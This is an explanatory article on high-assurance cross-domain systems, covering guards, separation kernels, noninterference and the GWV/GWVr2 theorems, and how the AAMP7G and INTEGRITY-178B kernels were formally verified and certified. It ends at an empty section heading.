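# Formally verified separation kernels and guards in high-assurance cross-domain systems

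## Cross-domain systems, guards and separation kernels

A cross-domain system is equipment that lets chosen information pass between computer networks of different sensitivity and blocks the rest. Its main users are armed forces and intelligence agencies, which keep their unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks apart but still need to move data between them. Each of these networks is a security domain, meaning a network or computer under one security policy. When two domains are connected, the more sensitive one is called the high side and the other the low side. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for gateways* (2025) refer readers to special cross-domain rules when either connected domain is Secret or Top Secret, a level at which an ordinary network gateway is not enough.

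The most trusted cross-domain systems rely on two programs. A separation kernel keeps the software components on one computer apart, and a guard controls which messages may pass between them. Both can be small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that they behave as specified, with a computer checking the proof.

### Sending a vehicle track to a coalition

Suppose an army keeps a live map of vehicles on a Secret network and wants to share it with a coalition network that several partner countries use. Each entry on the map, called a track, contains an identifier, a position, a speed, a time, and the name of the sensor that saw the vehicle. The partners are allowed to see the position to the nearest kilometre, but not the exact position or the sensor's name, because both reveal how good the army's sensors are.

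The simplest way to move data between networks is to carry a disc from one to the other. Arnold (2016), in *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, a US Army engineering report, calls this slow and error-prone, though often standard practice. A security officer must review any data going from a classified network to an unclassified one, and Arnold reports that officers withhold anything they are unsure of. The method is therefore unsuitable for sharing the positions of moving vehicles.

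A data diode is a device that physically allows data to travel in one direction only. A common design is a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. One of Arnold's examples is a cable that sends soldiers' unclassified positions up to a Secret system. For upward traffic like this, a diode prevents secrets from coming down through the link, whatever the software at either end does. However, the transfer is less reliable because the sender gets no acknowledgements. It therefore cannot use TCP, the internet's usual transmission protocol, or confirm that the data arrived.

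The coalition tracks have to go from the high network to the low one. A diode pointing that way would stop anyone on the coalition network from attacking the Secret network through the link, but it would pass the sensor's name along with the position. Filtering the tracks requires a guard, which inspects each message and passes, changes or rejects it under a written policy. Here the guard would delete the sensor field, round the position and reject any message that did not have the expected format.

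Guards of this sort have been in service for years. The U.S. Navy budget document *Tactical Command System* (2012) describes one, Radiant Mercury, that automatically sanitises and downgrades formatted data and moves track information from intelligence systems to operational users. Messages in non-standard formats need a human reviewer. The document mentions more than 420 sites. Four years later, however, Arnold had the impression that the Army's certifiers had approved Radiant Mercury only for upward traffic, and expected downward approval to be difficult.

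A guard also enforces only the policy people give it, and the right policy can be hard to write. DeLong, Hanz and Rushby (2009), in *An Application of the MILS Approach To Secure Information Sharing*, studied a training system for coalition air exercises in which each partner group was to get its own reduced view of the battle. The first design put guards after the training software to remove fields or blur positions. But the software merged data from several sensors before the data reached the guards. Blurring a position might then protect nothing, since an aircraft's presence on the map can itself reveal that some sensor can see it. DeLong, Hanz and Rushby preferred to put the guards before the training software, next to the raw sensor data, and to run a separate copy of the software for each partner group.

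### What a guard depends on

On an ordinary operating system, the kernel can read and write all of the computer's memory, including the guard's. An attacker who takes over a network driver in the kernel can copy the unfiltered track from the guard's input buffer and send it straight to the coalition network, even if the guard's own code is flawless. The trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold, therefore includes the whole kernel.

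Rushby (2008), in *Separation and Integration in MILS*, makes the same point with an encryption device. The device's policy is simply that unencrypted data must never reach the outer network. On a conventional system, though, showing convincingly that this policy holds requires evidence that the operating system, the network software and the application are all correct, because a malicious or faulty part of any of them could leak the data. Fielded systems have roughly this problem. The U.S. Navy planned to move Radiant Mercury to Security-Enhanced Linux, which has stricter access rules than ordinary Linux but would still leave the Linux kernel in the trusted computing base. Daughety, Pendleton and other US Air Force and university researchers complain in *vCDS* that current cross-domain systems have no formal proofs behind their trusted computing bases.

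An older remedy was to put the security policy into the operating system's kernel and verify the kernel. *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008) traces the idea to a 1972 panel that called for a "reference monitor", a tamper-proof mechanism that checks every access and is small enough to analyse completely. The kernels that followed typically enforced a multilevel rule, under which no program may read data above its own level or write data below it. This rule suits guards badly because a guard's purpose is to write data below its own level.

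The ACCAT Guard, an early American system, let messages pass freely from low to high, but a human officer had to decide whether to release messages from high to low. Its designers built it on a kernel that permitted only upward flow, so every downward message depended on special processes that were allowed to break the kernel's rule. Those processes had to be verified separately, which took far more resources than planned.

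### Rushby's proposal of 1981

John Rushby, a British computer scientist, saw the ACCAT Guard as a warning. His paper *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) asked designers to start by imagining that every component has its own computer, with wires only where information should flow. Much of the security argument can then be made by inspecting the wiring. A computer with no wire to the coalition network cannot leak to it directly, and only the few computers between high and low need close examination.

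Separate computers are expensive, so the second half of the proposal puts all the components on one machine. A separation kernel, as Rushby named it, gives each component an environment indistinguishable from a computer of its own and carries messages only along the planned connections. It divides the computer into partitions, each a set of memory, devices and processor time that the kernel keeps apart from the others. The kernel contains no notion of "Secret" or "coalition". The guard enforces policy, and it needs no special privileges.

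This design is attractive for formal verification because the proof can be split into two parts. One team can prove that the kernel separates its partitions whatever programs run in them. Another can prove, without considering interrupts, that the guard filters messages correctly, assuming it has a machine to itself. The kernel's proof does not involve message formats and can be reused in the next system.

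Rushby's example was the Secure User Environment, a working British kernel that ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, including data. Its designers kept it small by giving every partition a fixed area of memory and letting each program run until it voluntarily gave up the processor. They also banned direct memory access, which lets devices write to memory without going through the processor's protection hardware.

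The verification must also show that such a kernel has no communication channels beyond the planned ones. Rushby's method was to "cut" the planned channels and prove that none remain. In software, a channel from component A to component B is a shared object X that A writes and B reads. Rushby cut it by replacing X with X1 wherever A uses it and with X2 wherever B does. If A and B are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them. Rushby admitted that some readers might find this specious, since the proof is about an altered system, but he answered that the alteration is only a renaming, so its consequences are fully understood. Later definitions of separation allow for the planned flows directly, so they don't require cutting.

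### MILS: a small guard between two untrusted partitions

MILS, originally short for Multiple Independent Levels of Security, is the design approach that grew out of this idea. In Rushby's description, designers first draw the system as boxes and one-way arrows, arranged to keep the boxes they have to trust as simple as possible. Then they decide which boxes can share hardware and use components such as a separation kernel to keep those boxes apart.

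For the vehicle tracks, three partitions are enough. The input partition connects to the Secret network and may run an ordinary operating system, with all the drivers and network software that this requires. The guard partition holds the guard and a minimal support library. The output partition connects to the coalition network and can again run an ordinary operating system. Levin, Irvine and colleagues, in *Analysis of Three Multilevel Security Architectures*, describe a separation kernel's configuration as an assignment of every resource to a partition plus a matrix of permitted flows. For this system the matrix is nearly empty:

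| From | To input | To guard | To output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (Secret side) | – | write | none |
| Guard | none | – | write |
| Output (coalition side) | none | none | – |

An attacker who takes over the output partition finds only tracks that the guard has already released, so there is nothing secret to steal. An attacker in the input partition sees every secret and can send the guard any bytes, but has no direct channel to the output partition. For confidentiality, the trusted computing base therefore excludes both operating systems and consists of the hardware, the kernel with its configuration, and the guard. Rushby puts the size of a separation kernel at a few thousand lines of code. This arrangement does not prevent an attacker from falsifying tracks or stopping them altogether.

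A small addition to the permitted information flows can undermine a cross-domain system's security. If the guard has to tell the input partition to slow down, the designers must add a return path and work out what else could travel along it. In a system that sends data from low to high, this path runs from high to low and can carry secrets, so it needs a trusted filter.

Levin and colleagues compared MILS with two other architectures for systems handling several levels of classified data and judged that both gave better assurance. The version of MILS they examined sends all traffic between partitions through one trusted program that can read and write every partition. That program is much more powerful than the track guard, so their conclusion applies only partly to a system with three partitions and two permitted flows.

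### Covert channels

A covert channel passes information through something not meant for communication. The standard example is the processor's cache, a small fast memory that partitions take turns using. A hostile program on the high side fills the cache with its own data to signal a 1 and leaves it alone to signal a 0. A program on the low side then times its own memory accesses, which are slower after a 1, and so receives the signal without using any arrow in the diagram. Rushby lists other carriers, including processor temperature and when a program gives up the processor. Running the partitions on a fixed schedule helps with the last of these but usually reduces performance.

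A hostile program in the input partition can also hide secrets in messages that the guard is right to pass. It could encode them in the last digits of each vehicle's speed, and the guard would still accept the track as valid. The ways of hiding data are practically unlimited, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) points out, so a system that handles complex data can only reduce the rate of leakage. If each track left room for 10 hidden bits and the guard released one track a second, about 108 kilobytes would leak in a day. Rounding the speed as well as the position would reduce that amount.

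### Proof, testing and certification

Testing a guard means sending it sample messages and checking what comes out. A 100-byte message can take more than 10^240 forms, so testers can try almost none of them, and an attacker will look for one they missed. Human reviewers read the code and can reason about all inputs at once, but they get tired and skip steps. A machine-checked proof uses the same general kind of reasoning, but it is written in formal logic and a program such as ACL2, HOL4 or Isabelle/HOL checks every step. For the track guard, the theorem might be that no outgoing message contains a sensor name or a position more precise than one kilometre.

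The theorem covers only what it mentions. If the specification omits the speed field, a proved guard will pass that field. If the proof concerns a design document, the code may still differ from it. Rushby noted that, for the 1970s kernel under the ACCAT Guard, the proofs about the actual implementation were merely illustrative. A proof about code normally assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. An attacker can target such assumptions, so Daughety and colleagues overstate the case when they write that trustworthiness, once formally proven, "cannot be broken".

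Governments buying such equipment usually rely on evaluations rather than on a proof alone. Many of these evaluations follow the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating IT security. Its Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how much evidence the developer must supply and how closely the evaluators examine it. EAL1 requires little more than testing the product's functions. By EAL4, the evaluators also review the design and some of the source code. EAL5 and EAL6 add design descriptions in a semi-formal notation, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design but not a proof about the code. The level measures how thoroughly the developer's claims were examined, so a product with narrow claims can score high. Requirements for a whole class of product are set out in a "protection profile", and the American one for separation kernels, the SKPP, was written for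 roughly EAL7. Daughety and colleagues repeat an old complaint that evaluators under the Common Criteria end up testing the paperwork.

Governments already certify guards and kernels without proofs about their code, which raises the question of what a proof adds to certification apart from cost. A second question is whether a proved kernel and guard could help protect an AI model's weights, a use that none of these designers had in mind. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer could keep them in a model-weight enclave, a physically and logically closed computing area, and send all outgoing data through a single egress device with the proved kernel and guard at its core. A model's answers are free text in enormous volume, so they leave far more room for hidden data than vehicle tracks, which have a few fixed fields.

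## How separation is stated as a theorem

Proving that a kernel separates its partitions requires a precise definition of separation. In the earlier track system, let the input, guard and output partitions be HIGH, GUARD and LOW. The theorem has to exclude every information flow except those from HIGH to GUARD and from GUARD to LOW, whatever programs run in HIGH and LOW.

### Noninterference, and why a guard violates it

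Goguen and Meseguer, two computer scientists, proposed the usual starting point in 1982. One partition is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can change what the second later observes. To test this, run the system on a sequence of actions, then delete the first partition's actions and run it again. The second partition must see the same outputs both times. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the condition as:

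```
test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)
```

Here α is any sequence of actions, and `a` is a further action that the partition `dom(a)` uses to observe the result. The function `purge` deletes from α every action by a partition that is not allowed to influence `dom(a)`, and `test` gives the output of `a`.

The condition works for partitions that must never communicate, but it fails for a system with a guard. Suppose HIGH sends GUARD a track at 12.437 km, GUARD rounds it and releases 12 km, and LOW reads that. The policy has no direct flow from HIGH to LOW, so `purge` deletes HIGH's action and keeps GUARD's. In the purged run, GUARD has nothing to release and LOW reads nothing. The outputs differ, so the system counts as insecure even though it worked as its designers intended. Adding HIGH-to-LOW to the permitted flows makes the condition hold, but it would then also hold for a system in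 which HIGH writes directly into LOW's memory.

The only sensible reading Rushby could find of this policy under the 1982 definition was a guard made of two isolated halves, one receiving from HIGH and the other sending to LOW. Such a guard could never release a track. The definition suits transitive policies, in which permission to flow from A to B and from B to C implies permission to flow from A to C. Rushby proved that these are exactly the multilevel policies. The kernel under the ACCAT Guard enforced a policy of this kind, which the guard had to violate.

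Rushby's *Proof of Separability* (1982) compares each user's view of the shared computer with that of a private machine. If no user can tell the difference, the kernel isolates the users from one another. For systems with planned channels, Rushby relied on his cutting method. In 1992 he reported that cutting was subtly flawed, but that the method for proving complete isolation had survived with minor corrections.

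The NASA report *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1998) keeps the comparison with separate machines but allows the machines to communicate. A shared aircraft computer meets the requirement if a set of separate, connected computers could compute everything it computes. Di Vito considered adding exemptions to noninterference instead, but saw a risk of exempting too much.

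### Allowing influence through the guard

A few years after Goguen and Meseguer published their definition, Haigh and Young found one that fits guards. It purges fewer actions from the sequence, keeping any action by HIGH whose effect a later action by GUARD could have carried to LOW.

Actions are checked from last to first against a set of partitions that initially contains only LOW. An action stays if its partition may directly influence some member of the set, and that partition then joins the set. Otherwise the action is deleted. In the sequence HIGH, GUARD, HIGH, the last action is deleted because HIGH may not influence LOW directly. GUARD's action stays, and GUARD joins the set. The first HIGH action then stays because HIGH may influence GUARD. LOW must therefore see the same thing whether or not HIGH acted after the guard's last release. This requirement is called intransitive noninterference,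 and the track system can satisfy it.

The definition covers infinitely many sequences, so nobody can check it case by case. Rushby's "unwinding theorem" reduces it to three conditions on a single action. A partition's view is the part of the system's state that it can observe.

- Output consistency: if two states look the same to a partition, its actions return the same outputs in both.
- Local respect: an action leaves a partition's view unchanged if the acting partition may not directly influence it.
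- Weak step consistency: after an action, a partition's new view depends only on its old view and on the view of the partition that acted.

Induction on the length of the sequence completes the proof, which Rushby checked by computer. He also argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was probably wrong. The condition has to be "weak" because the older theorem for transitive policies required LOW's new view to depend only on LOW's old view. Releasing a track breaks that requirement, since what LOW sees next depends on GUARD's memory. Counting GUARD's memory as part of LOW's view would fix this step, but the same reasoning would then require counting HIGH's memory too.

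The definition constrains the guard very little. A GUARD that copies every track unchanged satisfies it, since HIGH's actions still reach LOW only through GUARD. Rushby treats what the guard must do as a separate problem.

Real kernels also fit his model awkwardly, because it treats every action as one indivisible step. *Formal Specification of a Generic Separation Kernel* (Verbeek and Schmaltz, 2025) describes work on certifying PikeOS, a commercial kernel, in a European project that began in 2012. Sending a message in PikeOS takes three stages (checking permission, waiting for the partner, transmitting), and an interrupt can switch partitions after each one. Verbeek and Schmaltz built a more detailed model in Isabelle/HOL, with interrupts and aborted calls, and proved that any kernel fitting the model has intransitive noninterference. *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, proves an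 information-flow theorem about the C code of the seL4 kernel itself.

### The GWV theorem

In *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy* (2003), Greve and Wilding, of the American avionics company Rockwell Collins, wanted a property that engineers could prove of a real kernel and then use in proofs about applications. The property is called GWV, after Greve, Wilding and their co-author Vanfleet, and it describes memory rather than actions. The kernel's configuration divides memory into segments, and two fixed functions describe the policy. `segs(p)` lists the segments belonging to partition `p`, and `dia(a)`, for "direct interaction allowed", lists the segments that may affect segment `a`.

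For the track system, five segments are enough. In this version a partition's segments are the ones it can read.

| Segment | Contents | Belongs to | `dia`: may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `h` | HIGH's programs and full tracks | HIGH | `h` |
| `inbox` | tracks waiting for the guard | GUARD | `inbox`, `h` |
| `g` | the guard's program and working memory | GUARD | `g`, `inbox` |
| `outbox` | released tracks | LOW | `outbox`, `g`, `inbox` |
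| `l` | LOW's programs and data | LOW | `l`, `outbox` |

Write `cur(s)` for the partition running in state `s`, `next(s)` for the state one step later, and `val(a, s)` for the contents of segment `a`. In notation close to that of van der Meyden (2010), in *Remarks on the GWV Firewall*, the theorem is as follows, for every segment `a` and all states `s` and `t`:

```
if    cur(s) = cur(t)
and   val(b, s) = val(b, t)  for every b in {a} ∪ (dia(a) ∩ segs(cur(s)))
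then  val(a, next(s)) = val(a, next(t))
```

After one step, a segment's contents depend only on its previous contents and on those segments of the running partition from which the policy allows information to flow to it.

We can check one step by running HIGH from two states that are identical except that `h` names sensor R7 in one and sensor R9 in the other. The policy allows `g` and `inbox` as sources for `outbox`, but neither belongs to HIGH, so the new contents of `outbox` can depend only on its old contents. Those are the same in both states, so the new contents must be the same too. The theorem gives the same result for `g` and `l`. It allows `inbox` to differ, because `inbox` may depend on `h`, and it will now probably hold different sensor names.

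When GUARD runs next, `outbox` may depend on `inbox`, so the kernel's theorem would allow the sensor name through, and the guard must stop it.

Greve and Wilding showed how the two jobs fit together by proving a simple guard, which they called a firewall. They call a segment "black" if it contains nothing sensitive. They assume that the firewall never turns a black outbox non-black and that no other outside partition can affect LOW's memory. They prove that if LOW's memory starts black, it stays black for any number of steps. ACL2 checks the proof in seconds.

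Van der Meyden gives a shorter proof that considers each partition in turn. While HIGH runs, `outbox` can depend only on itself. While LOW runs, LOW's memory depends only on itself, and all of it is black. While GUARD runs, the kernel's theorem does not protect `outbox`, so the proof uses the assumption about the guard. Van der Meyden also found that the original proof covers fewer systems than it appears to, because its auxiliary assumptions require the machine to have some state in which every segment is black. His proof does not require such a state.

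### What the theorem takes for granted

Engineers could misapply the published GWV theorem because it did not make clear what counts as one step. *An Analysis of the GWV Security Policy* (Alves-Foss and Taylor, 2004) reports a clarification from the theorem's developers that one step is a partition's whole turn. The kernel loads the partition's saved registers, runs it until some event ends the turn, saves the registers again and wipes the processor. Because the theorem compares memory only before and after the turn, it would still hold if a partition wrote a secret to an output device's memory and overwrote it before the turn ended.

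Alves-Foss and Taylor also built a counterexample with an untrusted auditor. In the track system, the auditor would be a fourth partition, AUDIT, that reads `inbox` to keep a log. The policy lets `inbox` affect `outbox`, and `dia` lists the sources of data but not the partition that moves them. So AUDIT may copy a raw track from `inbox` to `outbox`, bypassing the guard.

The loophole closes if AUDIT's program and registers occupy a segment that may not affect `outbox`, because anything AUDIT writes depends on its program. Greve and Wilding's firewall proof avoids the problem by also assuming that only the firewall can read the segments feeding the outbox. An engineer who reuses the kernel theorem without that assumption loses the protection.

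The theorem is also adequate only for a fixed schedule. It compares states in which the same partition is running, and since `cur` is not a segment, it does not restrict what determines which partition runs next. This is harmless when the schedule is set in advance. But if HIGH could end its turn early, the order of turns would depend on HIGH's secrets, and LOW might learn something about them from when it ran, even though every step could still satisfy the theorem. Richards (2010), in *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel*, therefore limits the theorem to strictly static schedulers, such as the one in Rockwell Collins's AAMP7G processor.

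### GWVr2: listing every dependency in a graph

Richards needed something more general for INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial kernel with a more dynamic scheduler. The generalised theorem, GWVr2, is a single equation:

```
system(state) = system*(graph, state)
```

The left side is one ordinary step of the system. The `graph` is a table, like the last column above, that lists the inputs on which each element of the next state may depend. `system*` can be thought of as running a separate copy of the whole system for each element of the next state. Each copy receives only the inputs that the graph lists for its element, and only that element of its result is kept. The kept elements together form a next state. If this always equals the real next state, no dependency is missing from the graph.

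A copy still needs values for the inputs it does not receive. The definition assigns them values that make the result wrong, if any exist, so an unlisted dependency cannot go undetected by chance. David Greve explains this construction in a chapter of Hardin (2010), *Design and Verification of Microprocessor Systems for High-Assurance Applications*.

The graph can include the scheduler by adding `cur` as a sixth element of the track system. Under a fixed timetable, the next value of `cur` depends only on `cur`. If HIGH can end its turn early, the graph must also list `h` as an input to `cur`. Since `cur` determines whether `l` changes, the graph then shows a route from HIGH to LOW that the original theorem could not express.

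The graph may also vary with the state, which matters for kernels that follow pointers. Suppose a step writes to the memory cell selected by a pointer, provided the pointer is valid. Under GWVr1, an intermediate version of the theorem, every cell had to list the pointer as an input, because any cell might have been the target. Kernels check pointers constantly, so everything in the graph soon depended on everything else. GWVr2 distinguishes cells the step computes from cells it only copies. The graph lists the pointer as an input only for the cell the step writes, and the proof must show that the other cells keep their values. Greve's chapter splits the equation into these two conditions, which are easier for a theorem prover to handle.

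The equation alone does not guarantee any security. If every element in the graph depends on every input, each copy becomes the complete system, and the equation holds for any system, even one with no memory protection. Richards points out that there is a minimal graph, from which no entry can be removed without making the equation false, and that adding entries to it never invalidates the proof. A proof of GWVr2 therefore establishes that the graph is complete, but someone must still inspect the graph to judge whether its flows are acceptable.

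Greve proved that edges can be joined end to end to describe several steps. In the track system, after HIGH, GUARD and LOW have each had a turn, `l` may depend on `h` through `inbox` and `outbox`, which is the intended route. It is the only route if no path from `h` to `l` remains after erasing the two edges by which GUARD fills `outbox`, from `inbox` and from `g`. With a fixed timetable, none remains. This check resembles Rushby's cutting, but it changes only the diagram, and the theorem is still about the real system.

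### Adding a shared buffer

Suppose a programmer saves memory by giving the network software in HIGH and LOW a common buffer, `buf`, which HIGH writes to and LOW reads from. The configuration records that LOW reads `buf`, but not that HIGH writes to it. The policy therefore allows `l` to depend on `buf`, but has `buf` depending only on itself.

If HIGH runs from the two states that differ only in the sensor name and writes that name into `buf`, the buffer ends up with R7 in one state and R9 in the other. The premises of GWV hold for `buf`, because the same partition is running in both states and the old contents of `buf` agree. The conclusion is false, so the proof fails. GWVr2 also fails, because the copy that computes `buf` gets a wrong value for `h` and produces the wrong contents. In Rushby's terms, the system violates local respect, since HIGH's action changes something LOW can see.

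When the graph is missing an edge, the engineer sees a goal that the theorem prover cannot prove. Greve's chapter gives a small example in PVS, another proof checker. A function adds the numbers in locations 3 and 4 and stores the sum in location 2, but the graph omits location 4. PVS then has to prove that the sums in two states are equal, given only that location 3 is the same in both. The engineer can see from the unproved goal which edge is missing.

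In the track system, the missing edge runs from `h` to `buf`. Adding it to the graph makes the GWVr2 proof succeed, with no change to the kernel or the buffer. But the graph now contains a path from `h` through `buf` to `l` that remains when the guard's edges are removed. The failure now appears when the graph is inspected instead of in the proof about the code, so a customer who hears only that the kernel "satisfies GWVr2" would not learn of it.

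### Time, hardware and the policy itself

These theorems count steps and do not measure how long each step takes. The survey *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) lists temporal separation apart from the properties that concern memory and information flow, and Di Vito explicitly left it out of his model. HIGH's activity can slow LOW's next turn without changing any segment in the table. An engineer can add a clock as a segment, because GWV permits a segment to change by itself. But the proof then assumes that the clock's reading when LOW runs does not depend on what HIGH did, which is false if there is a timing channel.

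The graph has no entry for hardware that the model omits. Greve calls a set of state elements complete if two states that agree on all of them must be identical, and warns that anything left out of an incomplete set could serve as a covert channel. A prover can check completeness only against the mathematical model, not against the chip. If the model omits the chip's cache, the set can be complete even though the cache can still carry secrets from HIGH to LOW. For INTEGRITY-178B, Richards restricted the formal analysis to the hardware-independent part of the kernel and analysed the layer beneath it informally.

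The theorems also take the configured policy as given. If someone enters `h` among the permitted sources of `l`, a correct kernel will carry secrets to LOW and every proof about it will still hold. With five segments, a reviewer can spot the mistake by eye. A real kernel has far more elements, so Greve proved conditions under which engineers can merge them into a few security domains without losing any flow between domains. The reviewer can then compare the smaller graph with what the owners of the two networks agreed to share.

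## The kernels certified with formal proofs: AAMP7G and INTEGRITY-178B

The GWV theorem and its generalisation, GWVr2, each helped a product win a US government certificate. Rockwell Collins proved GWV for the AAMP7G, a processor it designed, and the National Security Agency (NSA) certified the chip in May 2005. It also worked with Green Hills Software on a proof of GWVr2 for the INTEGRITY-178B kernel, which received a Common Criteria certificate in 2008. Both proofs are about models that engineers wrote in ACL2's language, so people had to compare each model with the real code, and no theorem covers that comparison.

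### A separation kernel inside a processor

Rockwell Collins uses the AAMP7G processor in satellite-navigation and information-security equipment. The chip implements many of its functions in microcode, a low-level program inside the processor that carries out ordinary machine instructions. The separation kernel is part of this microcode, so no operating system is beneath the partitions, and each partition can run its own.

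According to the chapter on the chip in Hardin's book, the system designer describes the partitions in a linked list of control blocks. Each block specifies one partition's share of processor time, permitted memory and starting state. The microcode goes through the list and runs each partition in turn. While a partition runs, a circuit called the Partition Management Unit checks the address of every memory transfer and blocks any transfer outside the partition's permitted ranges. Partitions can share memory only where the designer has given them overlapping ranges. In the track system, the ranges of HIGH and GUARD would overlap at `inbox`, and those of GUARD and LOW at `outbox`.

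The designer assigns each interrupt to a partition, and the processor recognises it only during that partition's turn. This prevents a busy device from taking time from other partitions. For example, a burst of traffic from the Secret network cannot interrupt LOW.

The microcode reads the control blocks itself, so no other software needs access to them. The proof therefore has to cover only the microcode that runs with memory protection turned off, which the developers call trusted microcode.

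### Two models and the proof between them

The engineers wrote two models of the trusted microcode. The low-level model has about 3,000 lines and follows the microcode instruction by instruction. It represents memory as a microcode programmer sees it, as one long array with two operations, read and write. The abstract model hides these details. For example, it represents the partition schedule as a list, whereas the low-level model uses pointers from one block of memory to the next.

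*A Summary of Intrinsic Partitioning Verification* (Greve, Richards and Wilding, 2004) divides the work into three proofs. The firewall proof showed that GWV was a useful property. The second proof showed that the abstract model has this property, and the third showed that the low-level model corresponds to the abstract one. The final theorem uses the abstract model's simpler vocabulary to describe a step of the low-level model.

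Treating memory as a single array made the third proof difficult. Suppose the microcode saves HIGH's registers and then reads LOW's control block. The save should not alter the block, but in a single array a write could change any location. The engineers had to prove in ACL2 that the two sets of addresses do not overlap, and some of those addresses come from pointers that are themselves in memory. They built a library of general rules for such cases, including one that a write to one list of addresses does not affect a later read from a separate list. *Formal Verification of AAMP7 Intrinsic Partitioning* (Greve, Richards and Wilding, 2004) estimates that getting ACL2 to produce the proofs took more than 95% of the team's effort.

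The theorem requires that the control blocks have the right form and do not overlap in memory. The functions `dia` and `segs` now read the policy from those blocks, so the engineers also had to prove that a processor step never changes the policy. The AAMP7G can let a privileged partition alter time slices and memory ranges while the system runs, but the theorem would presumably not cover a system that used this option.

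The model also represents only memory, selected registers and selected inputs. It does not describe the underlying circuits, so the proof assumes that the Partition Management Unit blocks every address outside the ranges in its registers. The proof leaves out timing, as GWV always does.

### Comparing the model with the microcode

Greve and colleagues state that the link between the low-level model and the microcode has "no proof of correctness" and that people must check it informally. They chose a code-to-specification review, in which reviewers read the code and the model side by side, and conducted it with an NSA evaluation team in March 2004.

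The engineers had laid out the model for this purpose, with a group of lines for each microcode address. At address 0530, the microcode copies the partition's number into a processor register with `P=T`, and the matching line in the model is `(st. Partition = Tx)`. Other instructions do two things at once. The one at address 052F turns off interrupts and reads the partition's number from memory, so the model needs two lines for it. If the engineers had forgotten to model the interrupt change, ACL2 could not have detected the omission and might well have accepted a proof about a processor slightly different from the real one.

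The reviewers also had to make sure that the model left nothing out. Rockwell Collins wrote a small program to find every sequence of microcode that can run in trusted mode, and engineers checked by hand that it had identified the entry and exit points correctly. The NSA team received this program's source code and output, along with the microcode, the model, a cross-reference between the two, an explanation of both notations and the proofs. The team then looked for any part of the microcode or the model that had no counterpart in the other.

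The engineers accepted the awkward model of memory because it made the review easier. A tidier model would have shortened the proof but been harder to compare with the microcode. ACL2 could recheck the difficult proof in about four hours, whereas the reviewers had to understand every line themselves. Greve and colleagues report that the review took up most of the evaluation time but little of the developers' own effort. The engineers and reviewers could still both have misread something, but they had only 3,000 lines to read, each with a matching piece of microcode.

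### The NSA certificate

The certificate allows a single AAMP7G to process information from Unclassified to Top Secret codeword at the same time. Access to codeword information requires clearance for a particular programme as well as Top Secret clearance. Rockwell Collins announced the certificate that August, and the notice in BATTLESPACE Updates' *New Technologies* (2005) describes the chip as a device for cryptographic applications.

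*Robust Verification Tools for Improved Secure System Evaluation*, by Hardin, Greve and Wilding, describes an NSA certificate for the AAMP7G whose formal-methods requirements followed the pattern of EAL7, but only for the development evidence (specifications, designs and proofs). A full EAL7 evaluation would also cover matters such as testing, delivery and user guidance, so the AAMP7G's listing as certified at EAL7 in the preface to Hardin's book is a simplification.

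The proof behind the certificate covers the AAMP7G's partitioning but not the programs inside the partitions, such as the Turnstile guard that Rockwell Collins built on the chip. For proofs about programs, the company wrote a separate model of the processor's whole instruction set, about 100,000 lines long with its supporting libraries. Engineers checked that model by running the processor's acceptance tests on it.

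### Rewriting INTEGRITY-178B in ACL2

INTEGRITY-178B is a software kernel, written mostly in C, that Green Hills first sold for aircraft. It already kept partitions strictly apart, because a fault in a minor aircraft program must not disturb a critical one on the same computer. It had also met the most demanding level of DO-178B, the aviation software standard. Richards cites a comparison of DO-178B with EAL7 which concluded that such a product mainly lacked formal analysis.

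The Common Criteria do not allow a developer to submit source code as its own low-level design, so the engineers wrote the kernel again in ACL2, keeping as close to the C as they could so that people could compare the two. ACL2 has no loops, so each loop became a recursive function. For the rest of the code, macros let the engineers write C-like statements that expand into ordinary ACL2.

Richards illustrates the method with `RemoveFromList`, a function that removes an element from a circular list. Each element has a pointer to the next element and one to the previous element. If the list contains A, B and C, removing B means that A and C must point to each other. These three statements do most of the work:

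| C source | ACL2 model | Effect when removing B |
|---|---|---|
| `PrevInList = Element->prev;` | `(PrevInList = (* Element -> prev))` | finds A |
| `PrevInList->next = NextInList;` | `((PrevInList -> next) @= NextInList)` | A now points forward to C |
| `NextInList->prev = PrevInList;` | `((NextInList -> prev) @= PrevInList)` | C now points back to A |

The symbol `@=` marks a change to the kernel's stored data, as opposed to a temporary variable.

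For every function in the model, the engineers wrote a second function that computes its dependency graph. The graph for `RemoveFromList` records that the list's pointers may change and that their new values may depend only on the old pointers and the function's two arguments. Two lemmas show that the graph is complete.

The first lemma, which Richards calls the Workhorse Lemma, requires that two runs starting with the same arguments and pointers end with the same pointers, even if everything else differs at the start. It would fail if the function used secret data to decide what A should point to. The second, the ClearP Lemma, requires that a single run change nothing in the kernel's data except the pointers. It would fail if the function also updated a counter somewhere else. Together, the two lemmas prove GWVr2 for the function.

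Both lemmas assume that the element is in the list. If B belonged to a different list, perhaps one serving another partition, the function would change pointers that are not in the graph. Any proof about a function that calls `RemoveFromList` must therefore first show that the element is in the list. The caller's graph must also include every dependency in the graphs of the functions it calls, so the analysis builds up to a complete step of the kernel.

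Because nobody knows what the programs in the partitions will do, the model lets them make any number of system calls of any kind during a step. It treats interrupts the same way and handles them at the end of the step.

The INTEGRITY-178B engineers modelled memory very differently from the AAMP7G team. Their model arranges data in a tree, like folders and files on a disk, instead of at numbered addresses, and a pointer is a path such as `State.Struct1.Value2`. Two separate paths cannot overlap by accident, which removes the problem that had made the AAMP7G proof so hard. But real C programs run in numbered memory. If the kernel wrote past the end of an array, it would overwrite whatever came next. A model built from paths cannot represent this error, so the people comparing the model with the code would have to rule it out.

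### Formal, semiformal and informal parts

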